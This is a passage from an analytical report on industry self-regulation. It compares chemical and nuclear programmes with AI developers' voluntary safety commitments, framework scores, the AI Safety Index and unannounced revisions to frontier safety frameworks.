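*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, dealt better with the problem that companies choose whether to join. The researchers looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. If local officials put pressure on Dow Chemical's plant in New Jersey, for example, Dow becomes more likely to join the programme, and all its plants then count as members. That pressure shouldn't by itself change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to be due to the programme. This only works if cleaner methods don't spread between the plants, which the researchers tested for.

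An early version of the study covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found no reduction in pollution per employee, a rough proxy for pollution relative to output. Some of its analyses showed air pollution 7 to 9 per cent higher at members' plants. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants and put the increase in toxicity-weighted pollution at 15.9 per cent, while pollution at all plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year. The size of the harm depends on the method, but neither version found the benefit the programme promised.

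The same two researchers got a very different result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

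One possible explanation is that a serious accident hurts the company itself, since it kills or injures staff and can destroy equipment, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, put annual losses from accidents in the American chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion. A company that wants to avoid such losses has reason to take its peers' advice even if nobody forces it to. If the same is true of AI, voluntary programmes should do more to stop developers losing their own model weights than to prevent harms that fall mainly on outsiders.

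### What certification added

The obvious remedy for self-assessment is an outside check, and the chemical industry eventually required one. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's findings, the industry replied that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system. From 2005, members also needed third-party certification. According to Quality Digest, certifiers examined both headquarters and individual plants, and companies had to report their performance for publication on the association's website.

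King and Lenox's research seems to have contributed to the reform. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report that credits their work with a direct role in improving the programme. He also says successful programmes tend to have clear and impartial evaluation, a forum for changing the rules, and some coercive power, often from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

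However, certification had no measurable benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other plants before and after the requirement, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, it found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same approach for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect either. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, particularly for accidents, which are rare.

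This may be partly because the certificate showed only that a company's management system conformed to a standard. A plant could have all the right procedures and still emit as much as before. Similarly, if an AI developer's own safety framework requires little, an auditor could confirm that the developer has followed it even if the developer has done little to reduce risk.

### Peer inspection after Three Mile Island

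The American nuclear industry went much further. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had the most serious accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power. Later that year the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the country joined and stayed in, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the fullest early account of the institute, Rees judges this self-regulation a surprising success. The title refers to the companies' position, since an accident at one plant could threaten all of them.

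INPO's inspectors visit plants regularly and stay long enough to examine how people run them. In 2007 the institute had about 360 staff, and roughly a third of its technical staff were on loan from the industry, usually for 18 to 24 months. In 2006, more than 600 other industry employees joined its teams for short assignments. A company therefore faces inspectors who know how to run a reactor, and it also learns by sending its own people to inspect other companies' plants.

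INPO gives each plant a written report and a numerical score against a standard that is often higher than the law requires. It then checks that the company has fixed the problems. If the company hasn't, INPO's chief executive approaches the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which would make it hard for the company to get insurance. INPO had never needed to do this by 2007. The industry's mutual insurer could also read the inspection reports for problems that affected whether it should cover a plant.

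The reports are otherwise confidential. INPO relies on pressure from other executives and the insurer more than on public embarrassment, and operators may speak more openly to inspectors if the findings won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But the public has to trust a system it can't see. As a partial safeguard, INPO must make sure that any defect the law requires a company to report reaches the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

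Performance did improve. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 per cent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Radiation doses and industrial accident rates had fallen by a factor of seven.

INPO published these figures itself, and they don't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO. All the operators joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with, as there were in the chemical industry. Operators had learned from experience and had a commercial reason to keep reactors running, which may explain some of the improvement. Peer inspection also missed problems. In 2002, after inspecting plants for over twenty years, INPO reported that shortcomings in safety culture at the Davis-Besse plant had contributed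 to the degradation of a reactor vessel's lid.

People who credit INPO disagree about the source of its power. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, emphasise the threat of intervention by the NRC. They report that INPO twice revealed its assessments to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Jack Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, has a much lower opinion of the NRC's inspectors and gives more weight to the Price-Anderson Act. This federal law on nuclear liability in effect made the operators one another's insurers, so each had a direct financial interest in how the others ran their plants.

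The NRC was not always a forceful regulator. The Project on Government Oversight complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that it had left some "high priority" safety issues open for nearly twenty years. But even a slow regulator can order a shutdown, which a trade association can't do. According to Morse, in *BP Deepwater Horizon*, the commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill thought the oil industry could improve its safety culture by creating a body like INPO to supplement government regulation.

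### Inspection, sanctions and shared liability

The two industries differed in three ways that could explain their results. Nuclear inspectors looked at how a plant performed, while chemical companies at first assessed themselves and later had certifiers look at their management systems. A nuclear company that ignored its inspectors risked its insurance and could expect trouble with the regulator, while a chemical company risked little more than an uncomfortable conversation. Nuclear operators also shared some of the financial liability for a large accident, while chemical companies mostly shared a bad reputation, which a trade association can repair through public relations without making anything safer.

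Two industries are too few to show which difference mattered most. The certification studies suggest that an outside check isn't enough by itself, but they can't show whether tougher sanctions or shared liability would have made it work. Chemical companies also had limited freedom to punish one another, because competition law often restricts the penalties that members of an industry can agree on.

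Frontier AI is more like nuclear power in that it has few companies. INPO had 27 members in 2007, and there are even fewer frontier developers. Companies in a small group can monitor each other more easily, and each suffers a larger share of the harm when the industry gets a bad name.

AI developers mostly lack the other conditions. Government regulation limited economic competition between nuclear utilities when they founded INPO, so they lost little by explaining to one another how to run a plant well. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and what an inspector learned about one company's methods could be very valuable to another. INPO's members were also under a single national regulator that could close any of them down, while frontier developers are spread across several countries, including China. No equivalent of Price-Anderson makes one developer pay for another's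 accident. A disaster at one developer might lead to harsh laws for all of them, but that threat is less definite than a required payment.

AI inspectors also have less evidence to work with. By the 1980s engineers could tell quite well whether a reactor was running safely, and they could count shutdowns and measure radiation doses. Frontier models have no comparable measure of safety, and a new model may behave differently from the one inspectors examined a few months earlier. Experienced reactor operators knew what a good plant looked like, but nobody yet has decades of experience with the AI systems that people worry about most.

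The law required chemical plants to report their emissions whether or not they had joined Responsible Care, so outsiders could check the industry's claims. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers publish no comparable record of harm or near misses, so a voluntary AI programme could fail, as Responsible Care did on pollution, without outside researchers being able to tell.

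## Do developers do what they have promised?

Checking whether AI developers have kept their safety promises is difficult because they word many promises loosely and do much of the relevant work in private. Researchers have mostly broken the promises into small items and looked for evidence of each one in the companies' own publications. The scores they give therefore depend on what a company is willing to publish as well as on what it does.

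### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, is the most direct study of this kind. It scored all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments. Seven companies signed first, eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The sixteen include business-software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe as well as frontier developers.

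The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 items, using the commitments' own wording. A company got a point for an item only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the item described. Press reports and leaks didn't count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 76 per cent, which isn't very high, since two people scoring at random would agree on about half. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

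The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 items, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent. OpenAI beat Anthropic by only one item, but the averages for the eight commitments differed by much more.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and risks | 64% |
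| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find flaws (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

Wang and colleagues give two average scores for protecting model weights, 17 per cent in their abstract and 22.9 per cent in their results. The averages differ only because the text lists Palantir, a data-analysis company, among eleven companies with no points, while the score tables give it full marks. Both averages are lower than those for the other seven commitments.

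This low score is hard to interpret. The companies promised to protect their weights but not to tell the public how, and a full description of the defences would help a thief. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. Still, for each of the three items on weight security, at least one company published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably publish more.

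The highest average, by contrast, is inflated. Half the signatories made no audio or image models, so they had nothing to mark, but the researchers gave them full credit. Without the four items on marking, the overall average would fall to about 47 per cent.

The scores for public reporting are more informative because the companies did promise to publish something. All sixteen described what their models could do, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got the point for reporting safety evaluations. Reporting safety evaluations does less to sell a model than describing its capabilities, so it is better evidence that a company took the commitment seriously.

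Some of the promises were too vague to score confidently. The companies agreed to "empowering trust and safety teams", for example, and only Google and Inflection got the point, because they had built safety assessments into their launch process and given their teams tools to block malicious users. The companies also promised to protect children, and Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing, and came to doubt whether commitments this general mean much.

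The companies' own accounts are more favourable. For *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories about their commitments. All but Inflection, which declined to comment, said they attacked their own models to find flaws. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, said the companies were "writing the exam by which they are evaluated". Wang and colleagues found examples of this. Meta claimed to have shared information about risks by publishing material on its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but didn't say whether the programme covered its AI systems.

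The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, since the association publishes technical guidance. But companies that already invest in safety are also the most likely to found such a body, as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did in the month they signed the commitments. The early signatories also scored higher, averaging 69 per cent against 45 per cent for the September group. Both groups had more than fifteen months to comply, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

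### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

Vague wording matters even more in a safety framework, which is supposed to govern a developer's most dangerous models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' commitments against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. The criteria are weighted differently, and a company can earn partial credit. On the criterion for an executive risk officer, for example, Anthropic scored 75 per cent for describing a very similar role. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25 per cent for mentioning a related role in little detail, and the median company scored zero.

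Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median company | Best commitment on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
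| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The median company scores a third of what it could by copying its rivals. The industry's youth doesn't explain that gap, although, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, it may explain low scores against criteria taken from aviation and nuclear power. The gap is widest for governance, where companies could also copy other industries without waiting for any scientific advance. For instance, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

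Even a company that copied all the best commitments would miss nearly half the available credit. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it will accept. The frameworks tend to use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them, so an outsider can't tell when a model has exceeded the company's limit. Most companies also scored close to zero for committing to look for dangers that nobody has yet identified.

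These scores measure what companies have put in writing, and a company may do more or less than its framework requires. Anthropic's results in the two studies are therefore compatible. Judging by its own publications, it did most of what it had promised the White House, but its framework commits it to only about a third of what Stelling and colleagues look for.

Loose wording also makes a promise hard to break. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who makes the final decision. A company that promises only to consider a pause could keep that promise without pausing. California's SB 53 now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large frontier developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves it unclear what counts as a violation, but a company with weaker commitments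 presumably faces less risk of a fine.

### The AI Safety Index from 2025 to 2026

About twice a year, the Future of Life Institute grades companies on their practices, whether or not they promised them. Its AI Safety Index of July 2026 covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside reviewers then gave letter grades in the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute turned the grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

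The table compares these results with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and with the July 2025 edition of the index.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
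| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

As of October 2026, the July 2026 edition was the newest on the Future of Life Institute's website. The first edition, in 2024, covered six companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, and the others got a D+ or lower, according to a magazine report quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

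OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by only 0.03 points, from just above the boundary between the two grades to just below it. One passage of the Institute's report still gives the company a C+. If all seven reviewers graded an area, one reviewer lowering OpenAI's grade there by a full letter would reduce its total score by about 0.02.

The changes at Meta and xAI are larger. Meta gained 0.22 points, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from D+ to C− after it published a more detailed one. Reviewers also noted that it had carried out more internal and external tests. xAI lost 0.52 points, mainly because its grade for governance fell from D to F and its grade for information sharing fell from C to D. For the first time, it also did not answer the Institute's survey, and answering is one of the indicators. Some of its drop may therefore reflect the missing response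 rather than worse safety work, but reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. DeepSeek lost slightly more than xAI but got less attention.

Seven of the eight companies that appear in both recent editions scored lower in July 2026. Their practices may have deteriorated, but the Institute had also added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and a new reviewer had joined the panel. The top three companies' scores fell by 0.07 points or less, which is too little to show a trend.

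Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the July edition as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding. The reviewers' comments support this better than their scores do. They wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pause pledges, and one reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B−. A company can apparently weaken its most demanding promise and still get a better grade, because reviewers also give credit for things like clearer definitions and outside reviews.

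The Index also reports a clearer failure. Z.ai and Mistral both signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which companies pledged to develop safety frameworks. Two years later, according to the Institute, neither had published one. They could have written frameworks for internal use, but outsiders could hardly hold them to documents they hadn't seen.

Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the Institute's criteria didn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that users can download and modify, and a developer has little control over a model once people have downloaded it. The objection is therefore fair for some indicators, such as the one on stopping customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. It is a weaker excuse for having no safety framework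 or whistleblowing policy, because a company can write either however it distributes its models. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said the Institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer.

The Institute is a campaigning group, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A careful developer could lose credit for rejecting that policy. The reviewers are independent of the companies, but they include the president of Encode, a youth organisation that advocates AI regulation. The Institute does publish the evidence it gives the reviewers, so companies can point out mistakes and readers can ignore indicators they dislike.

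The Institute also takes its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of the evidence, from SaferAI, though its own reviewers decide the grades. This means the Index and Stelling and colleagues aren't fully independent when they both rank Anthropic's framework first.

### Publishing a whistleblowing policy

A whistleblowing policy sets out how staff can report a concern, who will investigate it and how the company will protect them. Publishing the policy is one of the easiest safety measures, since a company that has one only needs to put it on its website. Doing so doesn't delay a launch and needn't reveal anything about how the models work.

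Few companies have published their policies. When the Institute released its July 2025 edition, OpenAI was the only graded company that had done so, according to Bug's *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*, a Croatian report on the results. By June 2026 Anthropic had too, bringing the total to two of nine companies. Meta and Google DeepMind had only described their policies in the Institute's survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

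The Index puts some pressure on companies to publish. It grades them on the transparency and quality of their policies, and its survey contains sixteen questions on the subject. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people in the industry who want to raise concerns, helped with the research. The scorecard may have encouraged Anthropic, which published its policy while the research was under way. But public ranking is at best part of the explanation, because Google DeepMind and Meta faced the same scorecard and still hadn't published their policies, and OpenAI had published its policy before the July 2025 grades came out.

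Publishing a whistleblowing policy takes little money or effort, but that clearly isn't enough to make companies follow one another. In Granovetter's model, the remaining companies either need more than two others to publish first or won't publish however many others do. Perhaps they see little benefit, since few customers would choose a model because of its developer's whistleblowing policy. Employees and journalists can also quote a public policy when the company ignores it.

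The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised the published policies they saw for offering several ways to report, including anonymously, and for covering AI-specific subjects such as violations of the safety framework. But even the best companies scored at or near zero on how they would investigate a report and check that the reporting system worked.

A good policy doesn't guarantee that staff are treated well either. The reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops a person from criticising it. They also cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind and an alleged firing at OpenAI. OpenAI's overall grade for governance fell from C+ to C even though it was one of the two companies with a public policy. The reviewers found no reports of retaliation at companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral, but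 these companies had no public channel for complaints, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that staff can speak freely.

### Would the companies have acted anyway?

A company can do everything it promised even if the promise didn't change its behavior. Rishi Bommasani, who later worked on the study by Wang and colleagues, told MIT Technology Review in 2024 that it wasn't clear what the White House commitments had changed, or whether companies would have taken the same steps without them. For example, developers were already testing their models before the commitments were made in July 2023.

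Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once, so they couldn't settle this as King and Lenox did for chemical plants, by comparing members with non-members over several years. They found that OpenAI had publicly met 25 of the 30 items by the end of 2024, but they can't tell how many it would have met if the White House hadn't asked for commitments.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford University, avoids one of these problems because it scores developers whether or not they have promised anything. Its 100 indicators measure how much a developer discloses about the data and computing power used to build a model, and about the model's capabilities, risks, distribution and effects. The first edition came out in October 2023, three months after the first companies signed the White House commitments, so it can't show what they disclosed before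 signing. The index also measures openness rather than safety, so a company that describes a dangerous model in detail could outscore one that has excellent safeguards but keeps them private.

The same lack of information affects the other scores. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It doesn't grade spending on weight security, because companies rarely disclose it. Wang and colleagues scored the same nondisclosure as zero. Readers can't learn from either approach whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights.

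Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as fulfilling them, fit each company's business, and require evidence the public can check. A company might, for example, publish a report six months after signing that lists what it did for each promise and what it changed as a result. The researchers praise Anthropic for keeping a web page that matches its actions to its commitments, though they don't endorse everything on it.

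The newest promises adopt only part of this advice. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, set up an internal team to oversee this, have an external party assess its safety practices, and appoint a board committee to receive the reports. The Center thinks these commitments add little to what the companies had already promised. The external assessor could see much more than researchers who must rely on published documents. But the assessor reports to the company's own board, so the public will learn the results only if the company releases them.

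## How have developers' written commitments changed?

A score for a safety framework applies to only one version, and companies keep replacing their frameworks. Anthropic published nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026. A company can use a new version to correct a mistake or to drop a promise, and someone who reads only the latest version can't tell which it did.

For *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, along with whatever each company had published about its changes, and compared old and new versions commitment by commitment. Five developers had never issued a second version. The other seven (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver) had made nineteen revisions in total, and Zhu traced twelve of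 them in full.

### How Zhu traced the changes

Zhu counted any statement in which a company takes on a practice as a commitment, whether the wording was as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. A relocated commitment appears only in another document or in a section of non-binding recommendations. Zhu then searched the newer version for commitments that the company had added. This produced 710 entries.

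Most rewording doesn't matter, so Zhu separated minor edits from material changes, which alter what a commitment requires, of whom, or when. Replacing "will" with "may" is material. So is deleting cyberattacks from a promise to test for several dangers, "including" cyberattacks, because the company no longer guarantees that test. If the promise had introduced cyberattacks with "for example", Zhu would have treated the deletion as immaterial. When a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

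Zhu then compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, to see whether someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

Meta's changelog for 2026 clearly disclosed that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft used to promise a discussion of possible improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises one at least every twelve. Its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the discussions could become less frequent, and Zhu called this change partly announced. OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing, and left only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. None of the twelve items in its changelog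 mentioned this.

The OpenAI case is a silent revision, meaning a material change that the developer's account doesn't identify. The term doesn't imply that the omission was deliberate, since whoever wrote the changelog may have overlooked the change.

### The silent revision rate

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account fails to identify. Zhu calculated it in two ways, because a partly announced change could reasonably count either way. If *M* is the number of material changes, *P* the number that are partly announced and *S* the number that are silent, then

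strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*.

Anthropic's revision from version 2.2 to version 3.0 in February 2026 contained 86 material changes. In its account of the revision, the company announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not mention 27. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is 58 of 86, or 67 per cent. The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 27 of 86, or 31 per cent. The strict rate is more useful to someone who wants to know whether a particular promise still holds, while the lenient rate is better for someone who is willing to compare the two texts and only needs to know where to look.

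Developers published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve traced revisions. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, and the accounts did not mention 64 per cent of them on the strict reading, or 30 per cent on the lenient one. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so it has no rate. The strict rate was no lower for revisions published after California's SB 53 took effect.

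These rates depend on the size of the unit counted. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, and treated a section as announced if the company had identified any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent.

Companies that wrote more about a revision didn't seem to identify many more of the changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and identified a third of the changes. Google DeepMind described its version 3.1 in 358 words and six bullet points and identified just over half, the best result in the study. Companies that listed more separate items tended to leave less out, but eight revisions are too few to be confident about this.

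A redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, solves most of the problem. Zhu checked the redline for Anthropic's small revision from 3.0 to 3.1 and found that it marked all five material changes. The accompanying prose alone would have left two of the five undisclosed on the strict reading. Anthropic has published a redline for every version since 2.2 except 3.0, its largest revision. Readers of a redline must still work out which edits matter, so Zhu proposes that developers also list each material change and its direction.

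### More weakening than strengthening

The table shows what Zhu found for each company, with xAI's four revisions combined.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 (April 2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
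| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version (February 2026) | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 (July 2026) | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions (2025 to 2026) | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

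Zhu reports 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 of which (75 per cent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. (The table adds up to 307, but the percentage is the same.) The older versions contained about 540 commitments, so a single revision weakened, removed or moved more than four in ten of them.

The 75 per cent figure shows that when companies altered a promise they had already made, they usually loosened it. It doesn't show that three quarters of all changes made the frameworks weaker, because it leaves out the 173 commitments that companies added. Those and the 77 strengthened commitments make 250 changes that asked more of the companies, at least on paper, compared with 230 that asked less.

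The count of added and dropped promises doesn't measure whether a framework became weaker overall, because that depends on which promises changed. For example, a company that drops a pledge to stop training and adds two promises about internal paperwork has a net gain of one promise.

Google DeepMind went against the trend in version 3.1 by strengthening more commitments than it weakened, and Meta narrowly did the same in its version 2. Meta also added 57 commitments, a third of all the additions in the study. xAI's minor revision of December 2025 was another exception, but it changed only four existing commitments.

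Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings, and the rate was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 had the best overall record, yet its account identified eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings.

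On the lenient reading, however, the difference almost disappears, with 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings silent. The companies mentioned the general subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but they were less likely to tell readers when a commitment had become weaker than when one had become stronger.

Zhu thinks changelog writers tend to describe a revision by theme and lose track of the individual commitments under each theme. That would explain why they leave out changes, but not why they leave out more weakenings than strengthenings. An organisation that likes to display its safety measures would leave out more weakenings, but so would staff who were just enthusiastic about the new measures.

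### How far to trust the figures

Zhu wrote the coding rules, a version of Anthropic's model Claude helped apply them, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. Other runs of Claude then checked the coding, but no other person did. This is a little awkward because Anthropic's frameworks account for more than a third of the changes to existing commitments. There's no sign that Claude's coding favoured Anthropic, but independent human coders would settle the question.

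Two Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. They agreed almost entirely with Zhu on which had changed and in what direction. They agreed much less on whether the company had announced a change, too little by the usual standard to support even tentative conclusions. On this sample they put the strict rate at 52 and 55 per cent, compared with Zhu's 58, and the share of weakenings at 77 and 78 per cent, compared with 85. The headline figures could therefore be somewhat too high, but the main pattern holds.

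The lenient rate is more sensitive to how disputed cases are classified. When Zhu re-examined those cases, many changes moved from silent to partly announced, and the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent. The strict rate and the direction of the changes are therefore probably the safer findings to cite.

The share of weakenings stays between 67 and 78 per cent when any one company is left out, so no single developer is responsible for the result. But the study has no comparison group, and companies in other industries may revise their safety standards just as quietly.

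### Anthropic's pause pledge

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the required safety procedures.

Anthropic weakened this pledge long before it attracted much attention. Version 2.0 of its policy, released in October 2024, promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve simpler interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account. Version 2.2 still included a narrower pledge. If a model in training proved at least as capable as one that already needed stricter security,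 Anthropic would pause training until that security was ready.

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge as well. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call this version the policy's most significant update so far. The nearest replacement is a promise to delay development and release as needed when Anthropic is in the lead, meaning it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The promise doesn't cover a close race, when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners.

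Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the new version. The first was that its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but those results didn't settle how dangerous the models were, and a long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. More powerful models also came out before such studies finished. Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

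Anthropic had also hoped that governments would have stepped in by the time models became dangerous enough to need the most demanding safeguards, but policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Finally, Anthropic thought a single company might be unable to build those safeguards. It cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which describes a security standard for model weights meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. RAND considers the standard "currently not possible" and expects companies would need help from the national security community to meet it.

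If a company can't tell whether its model is dangerous, it has reason to improve its tests, and perhaps to be more cautious, but hardly to drop a pause. The third reason is stronger, because a company that promises to stop until it has protection that nobody can build has promised to stop indefinitely while its rivals carry on. Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the required safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and it chose to weaken the promise openly instead.

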